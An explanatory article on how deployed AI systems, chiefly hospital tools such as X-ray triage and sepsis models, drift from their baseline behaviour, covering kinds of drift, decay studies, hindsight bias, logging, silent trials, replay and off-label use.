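# Model drift after launch: how a deployed AI system departs from its intended behaviour, and how to detect it

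## What drift means for a deployed AI system

Model drift is a change after launch that moves an AI system's behaviour or performance away from its baseline, which is the record of how the system did at acceptance and in its first weeks of use. At the core of the system is a model, a mathematical function fitted to past data. Developers test the model on one set of people and conditions, and a hospital or a regulator approves it based on those tests. It is then used on other people, in other seasons and with other equipment. Even if the model stays the same, its error rate can rise, because the error rate depends on the incoming cases as well as on the model.

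Drift affects driving software, chatbots and commercial language models, but much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors often eventually learn what was wrong with a patient and can compare that with the software's output. Regulation also gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason to look for drift. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) set out the views of an expert group that Britain's medicines regulator convened. They note that a developer must provide evidence that a medical device performs as intended throughout its lifecycle, while healthcare data keep changing.

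### The model and the system around it

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the larger system that makes it useful: data sources, serving software, the application that uses the output, and the people who run it and act on it. Suppose a hospital has a tool that sorts chest X-rays. Scanners produce the images, a gateway passes them on, and the model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Scans that score above a threshold are flagged and go to the top of a radiologist's list. All of this is the deployed system. Its behaviour can change while the model file stays the same, because someone lowers the threshold, the gateway starts to shrink the images, or radiologists stop taking the flags seriously at night. The vendor can also replace the model without telling anyone, which is called a silent update. Naveed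 and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring and found none that covered the whole system. Most of the effort goes into the step where the model turns an input into an output.

Identifying a departure from intended behaviour requires a written record of that behaviour. Part of that record is the statement of intended use. For the X-ray tool, this might limit use to frontal images of adults from specified makes of scanner, and to ordering the reading list, not replacing the reading. Running the tool on children would breach that statement even if none of its performance figures worsened. The record also includes the acceptance figures, which show how well the tool performed when the hospital adopted it and make sense only alongside the intended use. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, insist that laboratories validate a tool for its specific purpose,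 since triage and a second reading of the same slide have different requirements. A question to a chatbot rarely has one right answer, so the developer needs a behaviour specification that sets out how the chatbot should respond, what it should refuse and when it should send the user to a human.

### What the acceptance figures measure

The X-ray tool reads 10,000 scans a month, of which 500 (5%) show disease. At acceptance, its sensitivity was 90%, so it flagged 450 of the 500 diseased scans and missed 50. Its specificity, the share of healthy scans it leaves unflagged, was also 90%, so it wrongly flagged 950 of the 9,500 healthy scans. The radiologist therefore gets 1,400 flags a month, of which 450 (32%) are correct. This percentage is the positive predictive value. About two-thirds of the flags are wrong even though the tool is performing as it did at acceptance.

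Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. A tool is well calibrated if its scores match how often disease is present, so that about 30 in 100 scans with a score of 0.30 show disease. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but would make a well-calibrated tool understate the probability of disease.

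Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, with no retraining or threshold changes during the study. Calibration worsened in all four, often before any loss of ranking performance was detectable, so monitoring only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have detected the drift late.

Even the AUROC depends on more than the model. The Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the records software of many US hospitals, scores patients about every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested its second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. When they simulated the common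 hospital practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after one fires, the same model's AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance.

### Which part of the data has changed

A little notation helps here. Let x be an input (a scan), y its label (the right answer, here disease or no disease) and f the fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. The loss ℓ is a number for how bad an error is. In period t, inputs and labels turn up together with probability Pₜ(x, y), and the system's performance in that period is its expected loss:

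Rₜ(f) = Σ Pₜ(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The sum runs over all combinations of input and label. As long as f and ℓ stay fixed, only a change in Pₜ can move Rₜ. That probability splits in two ways:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x) = Pₜ(y) · Pₜ(x | y)

**Covariate shift** is a change in Pₜ(x), the mix of inputs, while Pₜ(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers, stays the same, as when a patient population ages. Tuttle and colleagues found a specificity of 99.2% among patients under 34 and 67.8% among those over 69. If twice as many of the older patients came in and nothing else changed, overall specificity would, on these figures, fall from 87.6% to about 84%, although the software would treat each patient as before. Sepsis was also ten times as common in the older group, so the overall share of patients with sepsis would rise too. Real changes usually involve more than one kind of drift.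 Covariate shift can also improve average performance if the new patients are of a kind the model handles well.

**Prevalence shift** is a change in Pₜ(y), the share of cases with each right answer, while diseased scans go on looking like diseased scans and healthy ones like healthy ones. Hospitals met an extreme case in the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as Rotalinti and colleagues recall, pneumonia rates jumped. For the X-ray tool, take a fall from 5% to 2%:

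| Per 10,000 scans | 5% with disease | 2% with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans | 500 | 200 |
| Diseased and flagged | 450 | 180 |
| Diseased and missed | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy but flagged | 950 | 980 |
| All flags | 1,400 | 1,160 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 16% |

The model has not changed, and neither have its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, but the radiologist now opens six flagged scans to find one diseased patient, up from three. Calibration has also worsened. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease fall by the same factor for every scan, about 0.39 here, so only 14 in 100 patients with a score of 0.30 now have the disease.

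Whether the tool got worse depends on how the loss weights each kind of error. If a missed patient counts ten times as much as a false flag, the monthly loss falls from 1,450 to 1,180 because there are fewer patients to miss. A radiologist frustrated by the flags may still think the tool got worse.

The same arithmetic can make a tool's positive predictive value lower than expected from the first day of use, because developers often test on sets with extra diseased cases. Yousef and colleagues warn that predictive values from such sets may not apply to routine practice. On a test set where half the scans show disease, this tool would have a positive predictive value of 90%.

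**Concept drift** is a change in the relation Pₜ(y | x) that a new mix of diseased and healthy cases cannot explain. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the example of sepsis. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition based on signs of general inflammation with one based on failing organs. An infected patient with a fever and a racing pulse, but with working organs, could count as septic before the change and not after. The relation can also change while the definition stays the same, as when vaccination altered the link between catching COVID-19 and dying of it. Rotalinti and colleagues also count a new decision threshold as concept drift, but this stretches the term, since a threshold is part of f and doesn't affect which patients are ill.

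A fault in the data feed can look like any of these shifts. If an update to the hospital's gateway reduces the contrast of the X-rays, the inputs change as they would in covariate shift. If the gateway drops every scan from the emergency department, the share of scans with disease falls, as it would in a prevalence shift. If a database error attaches reports to the wrong patients, the relation between images and diagnoses seems to change, even though the true relation is the same. In these cases the remedy is to repair the feed, because retraining the model on the faulty data would build the fault into it.

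Some equipment changes are hard to classify. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machines. They class this as covariate drift because the images changed, but the same pixel values may no longer have represented the same tissue, in which case Pₜ(y | x) changed too. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data had a stronger and more consistent association with decline than changes in the patient population did, so it is sensible to check the data feed first.

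Engineers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which of these has happened. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that correcting for prevalence shift when the real change is covariate shift can make calibration worse. For example, the X-ray tool's average score might drop because younger patients are coming in, and the lower scores might be right for them. If an engineer mistakes this for a general fall in prevalence and lowers every score, all the scores will be too low.

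### Chance, and systems that were inadequate at launch

Measured sensitivity varies from month to month by chance. With 500 diseased scans and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured figure will fall between about 87% and 93% in 95% of months. At 2% prevalence there are only 200 diseased scans, and the range widens to 86–94%. Over a year, there is close to an even chance that at least one month falls outside the range even if nothing is wrong. A single month at 88% is therefore weak evidence of drift, but a whole year at that level would be strong evidence.

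Other systems perform badly in use because they were never good enough for the job. The standard example is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. A University of Michigan team tested it retrospectively on the university's own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and alerted on 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

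The Michigan study cannot show that the model's performance declined over time, although Fosset and colleagues present it that way. It covers a single period of under eleven months, with no earlier measurement at Michigan for comparison. The model also identified 33% of sepsis cases, not the 7% they report. The 7% counts only the septic patients whom the model flagged and whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The 2016 change in the definition of sepsis does not support their reading either, because it came two years before the model's release.

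Epic's sepsis labels explain the gap between 0.63 and the company's own figures. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, says that Epic took the labels from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 using all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, using only those made before any sign of treatment. All three figures came from the same model and patients, so the passage of time did not cause the differences. A hospital that compares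 its own 0.62 with a brochure's 0.83 would be mistaken to conclude that the model has drifted.

In 2022, Epic replaced the model with version 2, which uses a different method and lets each hospital tune it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. Version 2 still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

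### How often models decay

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to count how often models degrade. They paired four standard types of model that predict a number with 32 datasets (flight delays at 15 airports, prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel), making 128 combinations. They kept only combinations that predicted well at the start, and only datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict. They then simulated deployment 20,000 times by training a model on one year of data up to a random date, leaving it unchanged, and testing it some time later. To measure degradation, they divided the mean squared error in the later test by the error at training time. They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

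Some models stayed accurate for years on data with obvious seasonal patterns and outliers. A neural network worked well for a year and then broke down, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors grew, so tracking only the average would have missed the problem.

The 91% figure does not show that 91% of deployed systems decay. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover flights or shares, so they are not a representative sample of AI in use. The models ran in simulation on a single year of training data, with no retraining, no users and no staff to notice problems. The figure also counts slow, mild decline together with sudden failure. Vela and colleagues treated a model as still accurate while its squared error stayed under twice the original. If a model initially accounts for 90% of the variation in its target, doubling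 its squared error reduces that to about 80%, which is tolerable in some jobs but disastrous in others.

A fixed model's expected loss can change only if Pₜ does, so the "AI aging" they describe is not separate from drift in the data, even though they observed it on data that looked stable. Their charts show that the change in Pₜ need not be visible in a plot of the target, and that some models are far more sensitive to it than others. Error may also rise because a later period is harder to predict. Random start dates average out much of that effect, but not a steady trend. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which deals with models that predict suicide attempts, has a cleaner measure. It compares the old model with a new one trained for the same year, and divides the difference in AUROC by the new model's margin over 0.5. If the new model reaches 0.80 and the old one 0.77,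 the ageing effect is 0.03/0.30, or 10%. If both have dropped to 0.75, the ageing effect is zero, and the drop occurred because the year was harder to predict.

Measured decay is sometimes small. *Drift Happens* (2026) measured a decline of 2.5% to 2.9% for eight neural networks that classify texts from the preprint server arXiv, but it used a ranking measure, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier result, which used squared error. Results in medicine look worse. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of heart surgery in Britain from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence of decline across five risk models, and all four of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed moved away from their validation results. However, those four came from one organisation, and the study excluded any system that its owners had retrained or adjusted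 during that time, so it cannot provide a general rate to replace the 91%.

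## What to record from the first day, and why it cannot be recovered later

Kopanitsa could show a decline in four hospital systems because their validation results were on file, whereas the Michigan team had no earlier figures for the Epic Sepsis Model to compare with their own. The argument for instrumentation, meaning logging, sampling and measurement that engineers build into a system from launch, generalises from such cases:

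1. A claim that a system has declined compares its performance in two periods.
2. Investigators can measure the earlier period only from records that date from it.
3. Without such records they have to rely on what people remember, and what people have learned since then distorts their memories.
4. A gap in the early records therefore limits every later judgement about decline.

Later data cannot reduce the margin of error in a baseline measured from too few early cases. Suppose the hospital knows the X-ray tool's current sensitivity almost exactly, but its baseline of 90% comes from only 50 diseased scans. The baseline then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the hospital cannot tell a fall to 85% from no fall at all. With 500 diseased scans from the first month, the margin would be 2.6 points, and with 1,500 from the first three months it would be 1.5.

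Organisations don't always take that first measurement. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists setting baselines among the gaps that workshop participants described. One participant asked whether anyone had established a baseline.

### How reliable memory is

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it turned out. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four endings had been. One group had only the account, while Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different ending had happened. Students who were not told an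 ending gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias remained.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested memory more directly in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Afterwards the researchers asked them to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The researchers could detect the error only because they had kept the original answers.

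A radiologist is in much the same position as Fischhoff's students if, after a serious miss, the hospital asks whether the X-ray tool was already unreliable in its first month. The size of the hindsight bias could well be different, since the students were judging wars and diplomacy, not the error rate of a tool they used every day. But asking the radiologist to disregard the miss is unlikely to remove the bias.

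People can also misjudge a change even when knowing the outcome isn't biasing them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. They usually recorded their screens as they worked, and they reported how long each task took.

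The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it.

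The 19% figure also rests on the developers' own reports, but they reported on each task separately and the researchers made the comparison. The trial therefore supports recording each task promptly over relying on a general impression formed at the end, and it doesn't show that human reports are worthless. It also doesn't separate memory from other possible causes of the error. The developers' final estimate was close to their forecast, so they may just have kept their original belief, and METR researcher Kwa (2026) attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI.

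Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the screen recordings by hand and used them to test possible explanations for the surprising result. For instance, they checked whether developers had used AI on tasks where the rules forbade it, and found three cases in 54 recordings. Without the recordings, they would have had to ask the developers.

METR later tested newer tools in an experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero (from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks that AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its own data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and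 between 30% and 50% said that they had held back tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. By late 2025, METR could no longer get a fair sample of work without AI, which was the experiment's baseline. A hospital whose staff have come to depend on a tool may likewise be unable to measure how they work without it.

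A survey cannot replace a baseline that was never recorded. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 2 for March 2026 and, from memory, 1.3 for March 2025. METR says it has little means of testing whether such perceptions are accurate.

One of Kwa's own estimates depends heavily on a number that nobody recorded. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate the effect on research output, Kwa raised 8 to the power of the share of time that researchers had spent coding before AI. Without a record of that share, Kwa used 50%, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. This gives a 2.8-fold increase, which other METR staff dispute. A share of 30% would have given a 1.9-fold increase, and 70%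 would have given 4.3-fold.

### What a log entry needs

A log entry is the record of one case. Each field should be there because some later question depends on it.

| Field | In the X-ray tool's log | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Case code and time | A code in place of the patient's name, and the time of the scan | Which diagnosis belongs to this scan, and what happened first? |
| Input | The image as the model received it, or a reference from which engineers can reproduce it | Have the inputs changed? What would another model do with this scan? |
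| Output as shown | Flag or no flag, place in the reading list, time of display | What did the radiologist see? |
| Confidence | The score before the threshold, such as 0.31 | Are the scores still calibrated? What would another threshold have done? |
| Versions | Model, threshold or instructions, and gateway software | Which component changed, and when? |
| Cohort fields | Age band, sex, clinic, make of scanner | Which patients does the decline affect? |
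| Human action | Time of reading, and whether the radiologist agreed | Did the tool get worse, or did staff stop acting on it? |
| Outcome | Confirmed diagnosis, with its source and date | Was the output right? |
| Status | Ran, failed, timed out, switched off | Which patients did the tool never assess? |

Storing a reference to a scan saves space, but it is enough only if engineers can repeat every processing step applied to the scan before it reached the model. For a chatbot, the entry would also need the developer's standing instructions, any documents the software looked up, and the setting that controls how random the answers are.

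Several of these fields sit in different systems. The scanner stores its make and settings, the gateway stores its own version number, and the diagnosis is added to the patient's record months later. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named such fragmented logging as an obstacle. Giving each case one code that every system stores is easy before launch, and much easier than matching old records later by name and approximate time.

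Teams also need to decide at the start which cohort fields to record. A hospital knows its patients' ages, but the maker of a chatbot may not know whether a user is a doctor or a child. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes depend on who the user is.

The radiologist's response can reveal a problem before the diagnosis is known. The handbook chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), written for academic medical centres, recommends tracking how often staff reject a tool's recommendations. A high rate may mean that the tool is inaccurate and staff have noticed, or that it is accurate but presents its results badly. These problems need different remedies, and to choose the right one the hospital needs to know both what the radiologist saw and the eventual diagnosis.

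Developers easily forget to record the cases in which the system did not run. Suppose the gateway fails on 400 of the month's 10,000 scans, all from portable machines in the emergency department, where 15% of patients have disease. The tool then never receives 60 of the 500 scans from patients with disease. It flags 396 of the other 440, so a log of completed runs shows a sensitivity of 90%, the same as at acceptance. But the tool flagged only 79% of all 500 patients with disease. To notice this, the hospital has to check the list of scans its radiographers took for any that are missing from the tool's log. The chapter's other recommended measure, the share of eligible cases that receive an output, would also have revealed the problem by dropping from 100% to 96%.

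Use outside the official system is harder to count. Rao and colleagues note that staff who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to another one through a personal account. The official system then has no record of those questions.

A system must have no means of altering its own logs, because whatever made it misbehave could then also destroy the evidence.

### Silent trials, reference sets and archived models

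In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live scans before launch but hides the output from the people treating the patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* lists what this can show that a test on old data cannot: how many alerts the tool produces, how many are false on data as it normally arrives, and whether the tool performs worse for some groups of patients than the old data suggested. A month-long silent trial on 10,000 scans would give the X-ray tool a baseline that includes the gateway's faults and the local mix of scanners.

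The silent trial also gives the hospital a last chance to measure how the work goes without the tool. If scans with disease wait an average of four hours to be read during the trial, the hospital can check later whether flags shorten the wait. Once flags reorder the list, the hospital can get that figure only by withholding the tool from some patients. The labels from the trial are also cleaner, because no flags influenced the radiologists who wrote the reports.

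A silent trial cannot show how radiologists will react to the flags, so the first weeks of live use need their own baseline. The trial may also miss a season; one that runs from June to August would include few cases of winter pneumonia.

A frozen reference set is a fixed collection of inputs with agreed labels that the hospital runs through the live system at regular intervals. Since the cases never change, a change in the results means the system has changed. If the results on the reference set stay the same while performance on real patients falls, the cause is more likely to be the patients, the scanners or how staff use the tool. Engineers should feed the set in where real scans enter, ahead of the gateway, because they will miss any fault in the gateway if they send the images straight to the model.

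The reference set has limits. Its images come from the scanners the hospital had at launch, so testing on it will not show how the model handles darker pictures from a new scanner. Its labels may go out of date if doctors redefine the disease. And if a vendor trains the next model on the set, that model will do better on the reference cases than on new patients.

An archived model is a working copy of the system as it was at launch, including the threshold, the image processing and the software it needs to run. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a European course text, recommends a registry of model versions and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hospital can compare hashes to confirm that the archived file is the one that ran in the first month.

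The archived model allows investigators to separate a change in the system from a change in the cases. Let f₁ be the old model and f₂ its replacement, and let R₁ and R₂ be the expected loss on the cases of the early and the late period. Then

R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁) = [R₂(f₂) − R₂(f₁)] + [R₂(f₁) − R₁(f₁)]

Suppose the old model missed 10% of diseased scans at launch and the new one misses 16% today. Engineers run the old model on today's scans and find that it misses 14%. Four of the six points therefore come from the change in cases, and the new model adds two. Without the old model, the hospital would know only that the total was six. (Running the new model on the old scans gives another way of dividing the six points, and the two need not agree.)

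*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR could still give people Opus 4.6, so it did not have to rely on anyone's memory of the model. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't restore the baseline that METR had lost. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually cannot archive it. They can keep its answers to a reference set, but they cannot ask it new questions once the provider retires it.

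### One investigation, with the records and without them

In month 14, after a complaint about a delayed diagnosis, the hospital checks the X-ray tool. Radiologists eventually read every scan, so the hospital can compare the tool's flags with their reports. The tool flagged 410 of the 500 scans that showed disease that month, a sensitivity of 82%.

With full records, the hospital first compares this result with month 1, when the tool flagged 450 of 500. The rate has fallen by eight points (95% interval about four to twelve), so chance is a poor explanation. The monthly rate stays close to 90% through month 9, then drops to about 82% in month 10 and stays there. The model's hash and the threshold have not changed, but the records show a new version of the gateway software in the first week of month 10.

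The cohort fields narrow down the cause further. The tool still flags 360 of 400 diseased scans (90%) from one make of scanner, but only 50 of 100 from the other. An engineer retrieves those 100 scans from the hospital's image archive and runs them through the old gateway software and then the model. The model now flags 90 of them, so the gateway update caused the decline. Because of the update, the tool has missed about 40 more diseased scans a month for five months. The log entries identify the patients whose scans were left unflagged, so doctors can check whether the delay harmed any of them.

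Now suppose the hospital has only two figures, 90% from an acceptance test before installation and 82% today. Two radiologists, who both know about the complaint, give different accounts. One remembers the misses starting in the spring, and the other is sure that the tool never worked.

The old scans are still in the image archive, so an engineer runs those from month 1 through the present system. It flags 82% of the diseased ones, because the old scans now pass through the new gateway as well. The tool worked as intended for nine months, but this result makes it look as if it was never good enough for this hospital. The hospital might buy a new model because of this test and connect it to the same gateway. It would avoid this mistake only by luck, for example if the IT department had kept its own history of updates and somebody thought to ask for it.

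### What replay can recover

The investigation with full records relied on replay, which means running stored inputs through an archived system. Replay is an exception to the claim that the early period can be measured only from records made at the time. If the hospital keeps every scan and a complete working copy of the system, it can recompute scores it never logged. It can also investigate questions nobody had thought of at launch, such as how the first model would have performed with a lower threshold.

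Engineers can replay old scans only if someone decided on the first day to keep the scans and archive the system. Replay can show that the tool would have flagged a scan at 3 a.m. on a certain night, but not whether the flag reached the screen, whether the radiologist opened the scan, or whether a doctor changed the treatment because of it. Engineers also cannot replay a scan that the gateway lost.

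Replaying a user's question may not reproduce the original answer. Rao and colleagues point out that an AI agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of its answers to a certain question, and one user complains. An investigator who replays the question ten times has an 11% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. A thousand replays would give a good estimate of the rate, but only a saved copy of the answer would show what that user read.

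METR (2026) tried something close to replay, using 5,305 saved transcripts of work that seven of its employees had done with a coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The transcripts recorded what the people and the agent had done, but nobody had done the same tasks without AI, so the estimates of unaided time were guesses.

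### Cost and privacy

Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost. Most of the X-ray tool's log costs little to store. At 10,000 scans a month, text entries of a few kilobytes each take up tens of megabytes. The images are far larger, but the hospital already stores them for medical reasons, and the log can refer to them. Logs for language-model agents cost more to store, because a single task may involve hours of steps and long documents.

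One way to save money is to keep a short entry for every case and the full detail for a random sample. This costs precision. A 5% sample contains about 25 of the month's 500 diseased scans, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points on that month's sensitivity. It therefore makes sense to keep everything for the first few months, when the baseline is at stake, and to start sampling after that. Engineers will also want to keep unusual cases, such as those where the radiologist disagreed with the tool, but they should mark them as extras. If radiologists disagree on 3% of scans, and the hospital keeps a 5% random sample plus every disagreement, then disagreements will make up 38% of the stored cases. Anyone who mistakes that collection for a random one will think that the tool is in deep trouble. (An audit sample, which is random and has reliable labels, is a separate collection.)

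The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the fields that make a log useful also reveal personal information. The usual precaution is to replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere, under separate control. The hospital can't destroy the key, because it needs to attach later diagnoses. Codes also protect people less than they seem to, because the other fields may still identify them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activity may be enough to identify its user. Similarly, the time and place of a chest X-ray may identify the patient if it was the only one a small clinic took on a Sunday night. Recording age bands instead of birth dates helps a little, as does limiting who can search the log. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* adds that users should know what the operator logs and whether it will reuse the data. Some laws require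 logs and others restrict them, and privacy rules may stop a hospital from passing entries to the vendor whose model it wants to investigate.

Retention limits reduce the risk, but the hospital should set them to allow time for the labels to arrive. If confirmed diagnoses take up to a year, deleting the inputs after six months removes many of them before anyone can tell whether the tool was right. Once the labels are in, the hospital could delete most individual entries and keep monthly counts and a reference set that it has permission to hold for longer. It should choose those counts carefully, because if it keeps only totals by age band, it won't be able to find out later that the problem was with one make of scanner.

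## When people use a system in ways its makers did not plan for

The fault the hospital traced in month 14 was in the gateway software. A deployed system can also drift while its model, threshold and data feed stay the same, because its users and their working procedures are part of it. Users may give it unfamiliar cases, use it for a different job, or stop checking its output. Rao and colleagues note that most pre-launch tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, points out that people also change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model.

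### From a new use to a failure

Suppose the hospital opens a children's clinic and connects it to the gateway. The X-ray model learned from adult chests. In small children the thymus, a gland in the upper chest, can cast a shadow that would suggest disease in an adult. The acceptance test contained no children, so its 90% sensitivity and specificity don't apply to them. (Measuring accuracy in a new cohort is a problem of its own, which comes later.)

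Using the tool for a new task can do harm even if the patients stay the same. The tool leaves 8,600 scans a month unflagged, and 50 of them show disease. Under the intended use, these patients are only diagnosed later, because a radiologist still reads every scan. If a busy department decides that unflagged scans need no reading, those 50 patients go undiagnosed. The tool's sensitivity is still 90%, but the acceptance test measured it for ordering a list, where a miss does much less harm.

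Heavier reliance on the tool has a similar effect, and it can develop without anyone deciding on it. Suppose radiologists at first spot the disease in 45 of the 50 diseased scans that the tool fails to flag each month. Over a year they learn that unflagged scans are healthy more than 99% of the time, so they look at them more briefly and spot only 35. The tool and the radiologist now both miss 15 patients a month, up from 5. Neither a test that compares flags with diagnoses nor a silent trial can predict this increase.

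Workarounds can disable a safeguard without anyone noticing. If the gateway rejects scans with no date of birth, emergency staff with an unconscious patient may type in 1 January 1980. The scan goes through, but any later check on the patient's age is unreliable. Testers who used complete records would never have seen the problem.

Chatbot sessions can also become longer. A typical test scores the reply to a single message, but a real user may send hundreds, and each reply depends on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own mistakes.

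Some unplanned uses start on the first day, so the baseline already includes them, and comparing later months with it will not reveal them. To find these uses, the hospital has to compare actual use with the written statement of intended use.

### A child's scan in a list meant for adults

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals (2026), includes a case in which a device was used on the wrong patients. The guidance calls the case both a hypothetical illustration and an anonymised clinical example, so it is safer to read it as a realistic scenario than as a documented incident.

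An emergency department used an AI tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan. The tool was not approved for children, and it did not move the scan up. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the abnormality but did not alert anyone, assuming the tool would. The radiologist came across the scan later in the shift, and the report was several hours late.

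No monitor detected this. The department found out because the radiologist eventually reached the scan and saw that it should have been treated as urgent. Scans of adults and children went to the same list, which made them hard to tell apart, and staff did not know the tool's limits.

The guidance leaves open whether the tool skipped the scan or read it and judged it normal. An age check on incoming scans would have caught the problem either way, by sending every child's scan straight to the radiologist with a note that the AI had not assessed it. Accuracy figures for adults would not have revealed the problem, but if the tool was skipping children's scans, the hospital could also have noticed within days by comparing the list of scans taken with the tool's log.

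The department kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system so that all head scans of children go to the top of the list. Some healthy children now come ahead of adults, but a child's scan is no longer delayed if the tool fails to flag it. The guidance also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to radiologists, which would have helped this patient without any new software.

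Hospitals can easily use a tool on patients it was not meant for, because it is often hard to find out which patients it is meant for. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a study that found it unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children, and it advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor of which patient groups a tool is approved for. It also mentions a 2022 warning by the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that failed to detect bleeding in a child's skull.

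### Chatbots as companions and advisers

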